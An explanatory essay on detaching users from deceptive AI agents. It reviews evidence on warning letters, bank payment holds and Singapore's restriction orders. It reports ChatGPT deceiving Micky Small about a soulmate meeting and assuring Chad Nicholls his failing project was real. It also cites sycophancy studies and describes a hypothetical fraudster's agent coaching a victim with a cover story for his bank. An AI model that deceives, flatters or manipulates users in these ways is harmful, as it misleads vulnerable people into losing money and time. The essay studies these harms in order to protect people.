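# Helping users detach from a deceptive AI agent they already trust

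## What it means to detach from a deceptive AI agent

A deceptive AI agent is an AI system that gives its user false beliefs that serve an aim other than the user's. That aim may come from a criminal, a business model, or the way developers trained the system. The agents discussed here are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can converse on almost any subject. Some people keep trusting such an agent even after receiving a warning about the deception from a bank, a relative or an on-screen notice. The goal is to help these people detach from the agent. No settled method exists for doing this, and it is harder when the agent or its operator can adapt to the help.

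In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sent a Californian screenwriter named Micky Small to a beach to meet a soulmate who did not exist. Bond (2026) reported this for the US broadcaster NPR in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*. Small had been using ChatGPT to outline screenplays. That April, it began to write about her past lives under the name Solara. She found this absurd at first and repeatedly asked whether it was real, but ChatGPT never retracted its claims. Soon she was spending more than ten hours a day talking to it. When she checked the meeting place in advance and could not find the bench ChatGPT had described, it moved the meeting to another beach a mile away. According to the chat logs in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, she asked on the evening of the meeting whether the woman was really coming, and ChatGPT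 answered that it was "absolutely sure".

Nobody came, and back in her car Small asked ChatGPT what had happened. It dropped the Solara persona, apologised in its ordinary voice and told her that a real meeting was never going to happen. Then it went back to being Solara and said the soulmate was not ready. Small kept hoping. Four weeks later she went to a Los Angeles bookstore for a second appointment, at exactly 3:14 p.m. She stopped believing only after nobody came to that one either.

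At the beach, the agent that had deceived Small retracted its claims, but the retraction did not hold. Solara contradicted it moments later, so we can't tell from her case what a sustained correction would have done. Small was tied to the agent by both trust and attachment. Trust here means believing what the agent tells her, and attachment means an emotional bond that makes losing the other party painful. By May she had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's promises, but giving them up meant giving up a wife, a career in television and a companion she talked to all day.

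Trust and attachment can change independently, and the best evidence for this comes from an experiment on people without delusions. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, the researchers made it warm and eager for a relationship with some participants and cool and formal with others. Over the four weeks, people found the warm versions less engaging, but their separation distress, the sadness they felt when conversations ended, rose. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end.

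Liking an AI is different from believing it, and the AI in this trial was not trying to cheat anyone. The trial shows only that people can want to keep an AI more even as they enjoy its company less. Trust and attachment also reinforce each other. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes another four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the outset became more dependent on it. Still, the distinction matters to anyone trying to help, because proof that an AI lied affects trust but may leave attachment unchanged.

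### Three kinds of deceptive agent

A fraudster can use an AI agent to court a victim on a dating app and then ask for money. The agent's aim comes from the fraudster, who will notice when the money stops.

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, such as Replika and Character.ai. A company can tune a companion to keep people engaged, and the user's false belief may only be that the companion has feelings and will suffer if the user leaves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which companion apps emotionally manipulated users who tried to end a conversation.

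A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with and validate users whether or not they are right, but it has no plan to deceive them. This tendency arises largely in training, because developers reward the answers that people rate highly, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may be a default outcome of current training methods. Small's ChatGPT is an example. She was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself criticised as too sycophantic and has since retired.

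Some people would not call the sycophantic chatbot deceptive, because no human or machine set out to mislead anyone. Deception is traditionally defined as causing someone to believe something false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts a long-standing philosophical objection that this definition includes honest mistakes. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) applies the objection to AI with a thought experiment. A program flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it trades and does not admit it. The result looks like a lie, but the program denies the trade because of a coin flip, not because the denial would fool somebody. On this account, deceit requires an intent to mislead in pursuit of an objective. Even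 when a criminal uses an LLM to write scam messages, Shkolnikov attributes the deceptive aim to the criminal, unless the model itself chooses misleading words for their effect.

Others define deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2025), a review of the field, counts a system as deceptive if its signals systematically induce false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the system's favour, whether or not the system intends this. A sycophantic chatbot can meet this definition, because flattery earns approval and training rewards approval. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, exchanges that could distort users' picture of reality got a thumbs-up from users more often than average.

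The definition by effects is more useful to a relative or a bank clerk, who can see a false belief but cannot inspect a model for intent. Intent matters again once someone intervenes, because a fraudster, unlike a chatbot without a plan, will look for a way around the obstacle. The review concedes that its definition fits a single bluff better than deception that continues and adapts.

The difference is hard for users to see. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many participants came from a support group, so the sample shows what bad cases look like but not how common they are. All 19 had expressed a romantic or friendly bond with the chatbot. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and the chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against the user's belief, much as a con artist would, though none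 was involved.

An AI's lack of a motive to lie can make its false claims more believable. Chad Nicholls, an Ohio man with a background in coding, spent six months and a lot of money on a therapeutic chatbot after ChatGPT told him he had discovered a new way to train AI. The product kept failing its tests. He told CBS News that he remembered thinking, "Why would the AI lie to me?" When he asked ChatGPT whether the project was real, it assured him that it was. Someone who suspects a scammer can look for what the scammer would gain, but Nicholls had no person to suspect.

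### Four outcomes

Detachment has four parts, which researchers or helpers can measure separately. The harmful act stops, whether it is a bank transfer or a drive to a bookstore. Contact with the agent ends, the person no longer holds the false belief, and they do not return to that agent or to another that takes its place.

Suppose a man believes he is in love with a nurse he met online, who is actually a fraudster's AI agent, and he tries to send her $8,000 for an operation. His bank places a payment hold on the transfer, meaning that it delays or blocks a payment the customer has asked for, so the money stays in his account. That evening he tells the agent what happened. It consoles him, recommends a different bank, and gives him a cover story for the staff there, that the money is for a new kitchen. The hold has prevented one harmful act, but the man is still in contact with the agent,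 believes in the nurse as firmly as before, and now has a reason to avoid the bank that protected him.

Small's result is also uneven. Her trips and her belief in the soulmate ended, but she still uses chatbots, and forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels herself drawn in. That may be a good outcome for someone who finds a general-purpose tool helpful in her work, but continued contact would be a poor outcome for the man with the nurse, because every further message from the agent is another chance to ask for money.

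### How quickly attachment forms

An attachment can form within weeks, at least in people who have formed one before. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 users of Replika and Character.ai and had them chat once a week for four weeks with a chatbot that had no personality or avatar. After each session, participants rated the new chatbot on the scales they had already used for their own companions. In the second week, they rated their attachment to it 0.79 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than they had rated their attachment to their companions. The gap shrank to 0.37 in the third week and 0.24 in the fourth, and neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant.

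Hwang and colleagues conclude that companionship can develop rapidly even with a generic chatbot, but their data support a narrower conclusion. In the first week, the gap in attachment between the generic chatbot and participants' own companions was only 0.30 and already not significant. This suggests that people carried their feelings over from one chatbot to the next, and the paper also reports a strong carry-over effect. Only 84 participants remained by the fourth week, and those who left may have been the ones who cared least for the chatbot. The generic chatbot also scored significantly lower than participants' own companions in all four weeks on six of the study's 22 measures. Two of these bear directly on attachment: participants felt a less intense relationship with the generic chatbot and expected less distress if they lost it. Even so, the carry-over is bad news for the fourth outcome,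 because someone who loses one agent may need very little time to find another.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the better guide for people without an established companion, although a third of its participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Participants' sense of whether the AI was more of a friend or a tool settled within the first week. Separation distress rose by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. They had roughly twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye as people who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

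Earlier studies had mixed results on whether people grow more attached to a chatbot over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which people's social attraction to a chatbot fell over seven short conversations in three weeks, and a five-week study in which active users grew more attached but not more dependent. The 2021 experiment predates ChatGPT, which may explain part of the difference. None of this research involved an AI that set out to deceive people about anything that could make them lose money or a marriage. The studies describe how the bond begins, but not what happens to it after someone exposes a lie.

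### How common the harm is

The largest count comes from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, who used an automated, privacy-preserving method to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusional belief. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. Most of these users kept believing and expressed no regret. Among conversations with the potential for harm, actual harm was more common when the user was strongly attached to the AI or treated it as an authority.

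These percentages are small, but at 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers chose for illustration, 0.076% comes to 76,000 conversations daily. The study covers one company's chatbot and looks at each conversation in isolation, so it cannot follow a belief that builds up over months, as Small's did. The researchers think their figure for actual harm is probably too low, since people who later regret acting on a chatbot's claims may never go back and tell it.

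OpenAI counts users rather than conversations, which Sharma and colleagues count. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small changes in method can change the estimates substantially. Some of the users counted as attached may also hold no false beliefs.

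Neither count includes agents run by fraudsters. The Claude study excluded conversations in which the user had malicious intent, and in a scam the user is the fraudster, while the victim reads the messages elsewhere. The counts also don't separately identify the people who matter most here, those who are attached to a deceptive agent and have already dismissed a warning about it.

### Four views of how to help

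Almost no studies have tested an intervention on people with a long attachment to a deceptive AI, so arguments about how to help them rely on related evidence from bank staff, fraud-victim services, people who have left coercive groups, and short experiments with manipulative AI. Advocates of better warnings believe people will pull back if someone tells them early and specifically enough how the agent is deceiving them. Others would stop the harmful act first, by having banks and authorities block the payment whatever the customer believes, and leave persuasion for later. Supporters of help without confrontation want relatives, counsellors and former users, such as members of the Human Line Project's support groups, to stay close to the person and let them come to doubt the agent at their own pace. A fourth group would make the AI's maker or a regulator responsible for changing the agent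 or withdrawing it, so that the user no longer has to resist it alone.

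## The case for better warnings

Advocates of better warnings accept that most warnings fail, but blame how organisations write and send them. Someone who sees a poster in her bank about romance fraud has no reason to connect it with the engineer she writes to every night. General warnings are vague, often reach victims after most of the money has gone, and rarely come with follow-up. Advocates expect much more from a message about a victim's own payments, sent by an authority that already knows the victim is paying a fraudster.

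Over ten years, the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates mail crime, spent more than $50 million on general fraud prevention, including billboards, talks at senior centres and a television series about a mail scam. Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) note in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* that the service had no capacity to evaluate whether any of this worked. When it wrote directly to victims of one psychic scam, it used legal language that many of them probably could not follow.

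Most victims pay more than once, so there is usually time to reach them. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2025), in *Using scammers’ data to estimate the impact and importance*, analysed nearly 20 years of records from four mail-fraud businesses. In these records, 62% of victims had paid more than once. The 8.8% who had paid more than 20 times lost $1,771 each on average and supplied 62% of the fraudsters' revenue. The average gap between payments was 201 days after the first payment, but 20 days from the 21st payment on. This seems to favour sending a warning letter early. The averages don't prove that individual victims speed up, though, because only frequent payers reach a 21st payment, and they may have paid quickly from the start.

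Before designing their own letters, Langton and colleagues interviewed three former victims and two adult children of victims. One victim had no idea the mailings were fraudulent until the Postal Inspection Service got in touch, and another said they would have stopped sooner if they had known the chance of a prize was zero rather than small. Both comments support the case for specific warnings. But one victim had suspected fraud and kept paying anyway because daydreaming about winning was too enjoyable to give up.

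### Project Sunbird

Since 2013, police and the consumer protection agency in Western Australia have run Project Sunbird, which sends warnings to people who appear to be paying fraudsters in West Africa. Police start with financial intelligence data on transfers from the state to Benin, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo, then remove business payments and money that African residents send to relatives. Most of the people left on the list are in fake relationships with someone they met online and have never seen in person, according to *Operation/Project Sunbird* by WA ScamNet, the consumer protection agency's scam-reporting service.

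The agency then posts a letter to "the Householder", warning that the recipient may be the target of a scam and giving a number to call. If the transfers continue, it sends a more detailed letter, addressed by name, with a fact sheet for fraud victims. Officers also visit some people, bringing proof of the fraud and, as WA ScamNet's *Fraud intervention and prevention in Kalgoorlie* describes, real examples of the same methods used on other people. Meanwhile, staff try to shut down the fraudsters' email accounts and dating profiles.

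The early results looked good. Between March 2013 and July 2014, the project sent first letters to 1,969 people. About 66% stopped sending money to the five countries and another 14% sent less, according to the academic news site The Conversation. Among those who carried on and received a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% sent less. At that rate, about a fifth of the original group would still have been sending money if everyone who carried on after the first letter had received a second. Two recipients told police they had been on the verge of suicide before the letter came.

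WA ScamNet's *2015 Scams Review* gives later figures, and also checks whether people who had stopped started again.

| Letter | Year | Stopped in the first three months | Still stopped at later monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2013–14 | 74% | 64% |
| First | 2014–15 | 78% | 72% |
| Second | 2013–14 | 55% | 42% |
| Second | 2014–15 | 62% | 50% |

People who needed more persuading to stop were also more likely to go back. In 2014–15, about one in 13 of those who stopped after a first letter later resumed, compared with about one in five of those who stopped after a second. These figures may understate relapse. A third of the 4,708 letters the project had sent by the end of 2015 were follow-ups, which is more than the stopping rates would suggest, although some people may have received several follow-ups.

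The second, detailed letter went only to people who had already ignored the first, general one, so the lower stopping rate after it doesn't mean that detailed warnings work less well than general ones.

Sunbird's visits are designed for people who have already dismissed a warning, but the review evaluates only the letters. SBS News' *Broome scam victims 'need convincing'* quotes Dom Blackshaw, who led the police fraud squad, as he prepared to send officers to 20 people in the town of Broome. He said some of them had to "see the evidence in front of them", and months of grooming were "particularly hard to undo". WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird* describes a man who was collecting other people's money for a fraudulent investment scheme overseas. In 2013 he gave the consumer protection agency a legally enforceable undertaking to take no more, but he broke it. The agency went to the state's Supreme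 Court in August 2014 and, with his consent, obtained orders barring him from taking such money.

Australia's national consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), copied Sunbird in August 2014. In the project's first three months, it sent almost 1,500 letters in New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, and about 60% of recipients stopped sending money overseas for at least six weeks. It expanded the project the next year and sent over 3,700 letters. According to the ACCC's *Targeting scams* (2016), 75% of recipients stopped within six weeks, and the regulator had not detected them sending money since. The number of people it detected sending money to high-risk countries also fell, from well over 250 a fortnight to around 70.

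### What counts as stopping

Neither Australian project can show whether a person has stopped paying or has only stopped using the route that the authorities watch. Cross (2016), in *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses*, strongly supports Sunbird but warns that it follows people for three months and covers only five countries. Fraudsters had begun asking victims to send money to other countries, including some in Asia. Many of the victims she interviewed had paid into Australian bank accounts, which reassured those who knew the risks of sending money overseas, but the money quickly went abroad. Police had also heard of victims buying prepaid debit cards for fraudsters. Sunbird would count someone who switched to any of these routes as having stopped. The ACCC acknowledges that the fall in its detections may partly reflect money going to other countries.

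Some people who receive a warning letter stop sending money for other reasons. The ACCC illustrates this, apparently by accident, with the story of "Marco", a widower whose case is based on real ones. Over several years he spent most of his retirement fund trying to bring a woman called Alana from Ghana to Australia. The ACCC's letter confirmed what he had always felt deep down, but by then he had no money left to send, so his transfers would have ended that month anyway.

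Some of Sunbird's recipients may never have been victims. About 150 of the first 1,965 contacted WA ScamNet, so the project learned little directly about the rest. When recipients contacted the ACCC, it could confirm a scam in almost three quarters of cases. Someone who had made a single honest payment to Ghana would also be counted as having stopped sending money.

WA ScamNet points to a drop in losses across the state as further evidence that Sunbird works. Reported losses to relationship scams fell by 55% in 2015, from A$10.9 million to A$4.9 million. But losses to technology scams such as phishing, which Sunbird does not target, fell by 58% in the same year. Nationally, losses to dating and romance scams reported to the ACCC fell by 18.5%. Sunbird may have contributed to the larger fall in Western Australia, but Cross notes that a few victims with very high losses can change such totals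 considerably.

### The postal trial

Langton and colleagues tested warnings on American mail-fraud victims in a randomised trial, so unlike Sunbird, they had a control group. Postal inspectors intercept envelopes addressed to suspected fraudsters and return them to the senders about three months later with a yellow "Return to Sender" sticker. The researchers used the return addresses to assign households at random to three groups. After they removed undeliverable addresses, 2,253 households remained.

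The 766 households in the control group got their payment back with no explanation. Another 763 got theirs back with an official letter, addressed to "Postal Customer", telling them that inspectors had stopped their mail on its way to a criminal operation. It warned that scammers might be trading their details and told them not to pay for promised prizes or fortune-telling. The back showed a sample scam letter with its tricks labelled, including fake seals and pressure to act immediately. The letter never called anyone a victim, because earlier research suggested that the word could threaten people's self-image and make the message backfire.

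The remaining 724 households received the same letter and a campaign that invited them to become "Fraud Fighters". The letter came with a brochure and a card for writing advice to other people. Over the following weeks they received a fridge magnet with a flyer about the inspectors, a newspaper with other victims' stories and a crossword, a brochure about the criminals and how they spend the money, and a thank-you card. The campaign treated them as people who could help inspectors protect others.

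For four months, inspectors recorded which households again sent money to a suspected fraudster. In the control group, 28.6% did, compared with 26.2% of households that received only the letter and 23.5% of the Fraud Fighter group. The campaign reduced repeat payments by about five percentage points, or one household in 20. If the campaign had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.029; Langton, DeLiema et al., 2026, *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*).

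The letter alone was associated with a difference of only 2.4 points. If the letter had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time, according to a standard test on the published counts. The letter may have helped a little, but the trial cannot show that it did.

The trial also can't show that repeated warnings work better than a single one. The Fraud Fighter group did 2.7 points better than the letter group, a difference that is again well within what chance could produce. The campaign also had a different message from the letter, not just more mailings. The researchers had planned to send another group the letter and the brochure together in a single mailing, which would have helped separate the effects of message and repetition. They dropped that group because they had far fewer addresses than the 10,000 they had expected.

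Three quarters of the households also appeared in the fraudsters' old records, which ended in 2018. Among these long-term victims, the campaign cut repeat payments from 31.6% to 25.6%. This is encouraging, because the researchers had expected the campaign to work best on new victims. However, almost all of the improvement came from households that would have paid once. In the control group, 17.7% of long-term victims paid exactly once during the four months, compared with 11.7% in the Fraud Fighter group. The share who paid three or more times barely differed between the groups, at 9.1% and 8.7%. These subgroups are small, but the campaign seems to have done little for the most persistent payers.

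The trial probably missed some payments in every group, since inspectors could record only mail going to addresses they already suspected. Some households may also have posted a payment just before their first warning arrived, which would make the mailings look less effective than they were. The last Fraud Fighter mailing went out in early May, so the trial followed that group for less than three months after the campaign ended. If the effect fades over time, a shorter follow-up makes the campaign look more effective.

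Many recipients may have paid the letter little attention. In a survey after the trial, only about a third of respondents in the two groups that received the letter remembered it. (The researchers' text puts recall at about 60%, but their table shows that roughly this share said they did not remember it.) Most of those who answered a question about future warnings wanted to hear from the inspectors again if they responded to another scam.

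### How many people stop without a warning

The trial also estimates how many fraud victims stop paying when nobody warns them, which Sunbird's figures need for comparison. *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), an early summary of the trial, reported a relative effect of 22.4%. If a fall of five percentage points is a 22% relative reduction, about 23% of the control group paid again and 77% did not. The final report's counts differ. In that report, 219 of the 766 control households paid again, so about 71% did not, and the relative fall was 17.9%.

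The households in this control group had received only their own envelope back, and a larger share of them stopped than the 66% in Sunbird's early results. Sunbird's later three-month rates, 74% and 78%, are only slightly higher than the control group's. A project could report that seven in ten people stopped after its letter even if the letter had no effect.

The two groups of victims differ too much for a direct comparison to show that Sunbird's letters failed. Mail-fraud victims usually send small sums at intervals of weeks or months, so many could go four months without paying and still believe in their prize. A man who thinks he is engaged may send money every week. Sunbird's data also don't show how many recipients would have stopped without a letter. The letters more than doubled the stopping rate if that figure was only 30%, but achieved almost nothing if it was 65%, and the data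 fit either possibility.

A control group would show whether warning letters work, but an agency that believes someone is losing their savings will be reluctant to withhold a warning. When staff cannot write to everyone at once, they could choose at random who gets a letter this month and who gets one next month, then compare the two groups before sending the second batch. The ACCC could have done something similar when it extended its project to Victoria, Tasmania and the Northern Territory, by sending the first letters there in random order.

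### How far this applies to an AI agent

The postal trial has a control group, but few of its participants were attached to a scammer. The former victims Langton and colleagues interviewed had paid because they enjoyed gambling, felt lonely or bored, or believed they had won. Long-term victims reported a lack of companionship more often than new ones, and some people may grow fond of a psychic who writes to them. But a printed sweepstakes letter cannot comfort someone who has just read an official warning, or predict that the warning will come. One former victim said a scammer gave up after one or two letters went unanswered.

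Sunbird's recipients are closer to people with a deceptive AI companion, since most of them believed they were in a relationship and heard from the other person regularly. A criminal's AI agent could ask for money in the same way, and a project like Sunbird could find the agent's victims through their transfers. That would not work for someone like Micky Small, who made trips to meet a soulmate without sending money to a suspicious account. The company that runs the chatbot may be the only organisation able to see that she needs a warning.

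*The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema) suggests that warnings may work best through the same channel as the scam. With an AI agent, that means a warning inside the conversation, where the agent can answer it immediately.

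## The case for stopping the payment first

A payment hold can protect a customer who rejects the warning that comes with it. People who favour stopping the payment first argue that someone who has trusted a deceiver for months may not be open to persuasion on the day they try to send money. Money that reaches a fraudster is hard to recover, while most honest payments can wait a few days. The delay also gives bank staff or police time to talk to the customer.

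*You're made to feel like the criminal* (Dawood, 2022) quotes Ed Fisher, then head of fraud policy at the British lender Nationwide, on why a talk with bank staff often fails. Staff may be "unpicking a relationship" that the customer believes has lasted a year or two, and few people will accept that in ten minutes.

Singapore's government made the same argument in January 2025, when it asked parliament to let police freeze victims' bank accounts. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025) describes a 64-year-old woman who spent about two years sending money to a man who said he worked on an oil rig and would marry her. She kept paying after her family and the police told her it was a scam. A 33-year-old man who had sent S$200,000 to a woman he met on a dating platform tried to borrow more from his parents after banks and police had spoken to him. Police convinced both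 victims after several attempts, but by then the woman had lost about S$400,000. Sun chose these cases to support the bill, but they do show that persuasion can succeed too late to prevent large losses.

### What a teller can do

A visibly shaken woman in her sixties went to a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio, and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She turned down a cashier's cheque and a wire transfer. AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, describes how the branch manager, India Pitts, responded.

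Pitts took the woman into a private office, which slowed things down and gave her time to think. When Pitts asked about the boat, the woman couldn't give any details. She had left her phone in her car, so nobody could listen in or tell her what to say. After 20 minutes, she began to tell the real story. Callers posing as a sheriff, a police captain and a judge had told her she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she fed $15,000 into a cryptocurrency machine at a local store.

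Pitts asked why the police would want cash put into a machine. She also put the woman in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police, so that the warning came from more than one person. Then Pitts asked the woman to fetch the phone. The caller had been on hold for 40 minutes, and Pitts says this was when it "clicked" that something was wrong. The woman couldn't remember which personal details she had given away, so the bank opened new accounts for her and set up alerts. Even then she was only "99.9 percent sure", until officers at the police station confirmed that there was no warrant.

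The phone was out of the room by luck. A teller copying this would have to ask the customer to end the call or leave the phone outside, and a frightened customer might refuse. The scam was also easier to disprove than most romance scams, because a police station could check the callers' claim, and the woman must have been relieved to learn it was false. A man who believes he is engaged to a nurse would lose her by learning the truth, and he has no similar place to go to confirm that she doesn't exist.

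### Cover stories

The boat story failed because it had no details behind it, but a deceiver can supply them. Goh (2026) told Singapore's parliament in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that scammers coach victims on what to say to bank staff when transferring money. Scripted questions are particularly easy to prepare for because every customer hears the same ones and a fraudster can learn them from earlier victims.

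*The Psychology of Scams*, from the British consumer group Which?, shows how thorough the preparation can be. In 2022, researchers working for the group interviewed 20 people whom fraudsters had tricked into making bank transfers. One of them, Ruth, lost £9,000 to a man who claimed to be from her bank's fraud department. He told her in advance what each screen would show, including the fraud warning, and what to press to get past it. Another fraudster told Bella not to mention cryptocurrency in her payment reference because some countries restrict trading in it, and she thought he was looking after her interests.

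Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, thought she was moving her money out of a hacker's reach. The fraudster told her that a warning would appear on her first payment and that he would remove it for the next one. Her bank showed no warning the second time only because she had already paid the same account. His correct prediction made him seem to control her account, so the warning strengthened her trust in him.

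Some victims do not need a cover story. Susan paid £2,200 to someone posing as her daughter. She remembers a cashier asking something like whether she was sure it was genuine, and she honestly said she was. A question like that can only reveal doubts the customer already has. Asking how she got the new phone number might have prompted her to ring the old one.

Most of the coaching described in these interviews was about screens rather than conversations with staff, and only five of the 20 people had been in a romance scam. Everyone interviewed had lost money, so the research can't show how often a cashier's question stops a payment.

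JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, hired the behavioural scientist Elizabeth Huppert to study how scammers win people over. *How a Teller Stopped the Scam at the Counter*, from Advanced Fraud Solutions, reports that she has studied recorded calls between customers and scammers, and that she aims to "lower the trust in the scammer" and raise trust in the bank. PYMNTS's *Bank Tellers Play Detective in Face of Rising Fraud* says she works with specialists who help call-centre and branch staff. PaymentsJournal's *As Cybersecurity Gets Smarter, Fraud Prevention Still Depends on Humans* adds that the bank has had her pilot a "scam interruption team". Her approach helps explain why correct answers to a bank's questions prove little. The customer is choosing whether to believe the scammer or the bank, and may already have decided to mislead the bank.

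One of the bank's successes depended on a customer's existing trust in its staff. A caller claiming to work for Chase told an 81-year-old customer in Scarsdale, New York, to withdraw $9,000 and move it to a safe account. He also tried to keep her away from her branch by suggesting that its employees might be involved, according to IBTimes UK's *81-Year-Old Outsmarts 'Chase Bank' Scammers After Being Told To Withdraw $9,000*. She went anyway because she knew the staff, and a teller helped uncover the scam. People who bank only through an app don't have a familiar teller to ask.

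### Does training bank staff work?

Pitts had taken BankSafe, a free online course from AARP. Learners play a bank teller who meets an older customer under a fraudster's influence, and practise spotting the signs and deciding what to do. In 2018, AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology ran a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees from nearly 500 branches of 82 banks and credit unions, comparing those who took the course with those who didn't.

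Each trained employee saved customers an average of $865, against $70 for each employee in the comparison group, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*. AARP's headline claim that training saves 12 times as much money is based on these averages. In total, the trained group kept $900,915 in customers' accounts and the comparison group $54,384. The ratio between the totals is higher, at more than 16, because the trained group was larger. Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 1,040 trained employees and 775 others.

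Neither AARP's announcement nor Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, a short summary of the results, says how the researchers assigned employees to the groups or who reported the savings. If the most motivated branches chose to take the course, they might have saved more money even without it. If employees reported their own savings, the course may have made them better at recording incidents as well as stopping them. The trained group reported suspected exploitation at more than four times the rate of the other group. More reporting could account for some of the difference in savings, but probably not all, because the trained group also saved more money per report.

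A few large payments can also change the result. Four cases the size of the one in Columbus would add up to more than the comparison group saved in six months. Two more cases of that size in the comparison group would have cut the advantage per employee from 12 times to about eight. BankSafe's director co-wrote the research report, so AARP was partly evaluating its own product. The figure of 12 is much less certain than it sounds, but training probably helps, since the gap is wide and staff can't act on signs they don't recognise.

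The study counted money that stayed in customers' accounts. This is a good measure of whether the harmful act stopped, but it doesn't show whether the customer later tried another bank. "Financial exploitation" also covers much more than online deception, including theft by people the victim knows, and the study does not report results separately for customers who were attached to the person deceiving them.

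### Holding the payment

Britain's Banking Protocol, which the industry introduced in 2017, requires banks to train branch staff to spot the signs of a scam and call the police. It now covers telephone and online banking too. Dawood reports an estimate that it prevented £32 million of fraud in the first half of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The estimate holds only if those customers did not pay later by another route. According to Which?, people tricked into making bank transfers lost £583 million over the whole of 2021.

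Banks can also delay a payment. By 2022, their terms and conditions allowed them to do so on reasonable suspicion of fraud. The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations, which took effect in October 2024, then let British banks hold a payment for up to four business days if they had reasonable grounds to suspect it. Major retail banks in Singapore have blocked or held transactions that would drain large sums from accounts with large balances since October 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

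A few days may be enough for someone who has just had a frightening phone call, but Rachel Elwell needed longer. Over about three months in 2021, she gave £113,000 to a man she had met through Facebook Dating, partly because he said loan sharks were holding him hostage and would kill him. Her bank, Santander, stopped an international payment of £30,000, but then let her move the same sum to her own account at HSBC, which authorised the payment. Santander told Dawood that it had warned her repeatedly and raised its concerns with the police. Elwell stopped believing the man when she went to his supposed home and the person living there had never heard of him.

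### Singapore's restriction orders

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets police issue restriction orders that block a person's bank accounts. By default, an order goes to the seven banks that hold most consumer deposits, so a customer like Elwell couldn't move the money from one large bank to another. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer must reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, or withdraw cash or borrow for a scammer's benefit, and the order must be necessary to protect that person. Orders are meant as a last resort, after other attempts to convince the person have failed. Police might not issue one if, for example, the victim agreed to let a trusted sibling monitor payments through a joint account.

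An order stops outgoing transfers, including those made at a branch counter, and blocks cash machines, credit cards and loans. It lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times by up to 30 days each, for a maximum of 180 days. In that time, police can gather more evidence, ask family and friends to help, and refer the person to a counsellor.

People under an order have to apply to the police for money to live on. They can withdraw a fixed sum for daily expenses, and more if they show proof of a need such as rent or a medical bill. Sun resisted calls for automatic access because a scammer could exploit any way the victim gets money. Banks told the government that they could not exempt regular bill payments without major changes to their systems. The orders also freeze joint accounts, even those that are harder for a scammer to empty because every holder must consent to a payment.

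Police have used the power much less than the government expected. Sun predicted five to ten orders a month, but police issued 18 in the first year. They may have persuaded more people without an order, or applied a stricter test than she expected. It would be hard to tell which, because when the bill passed, police were not tracking how often their attempts to persuade victims succeeded.

### What happens to the belief

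According to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Shanmugam, 2026), police had issued 12 of these orders by 15 February 2026. They had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk of paying the scammer. Two had run out of extensions, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and police had approved their requests.

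Two of the three orders that had ended therefore did so only because the law allowed no more time. Police can extend an order only if they think they need longer to persuade the person, so they presumably still considered both people at risk when they granted the final extension. The nine orders still in force had all begun within the previous six months, and their outcomes were not yet known. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and they involve people whom police, relatives and banks had already failed to convince. But these cases suggest that six months without access to the money is sometimes not enough to change someone's mind.

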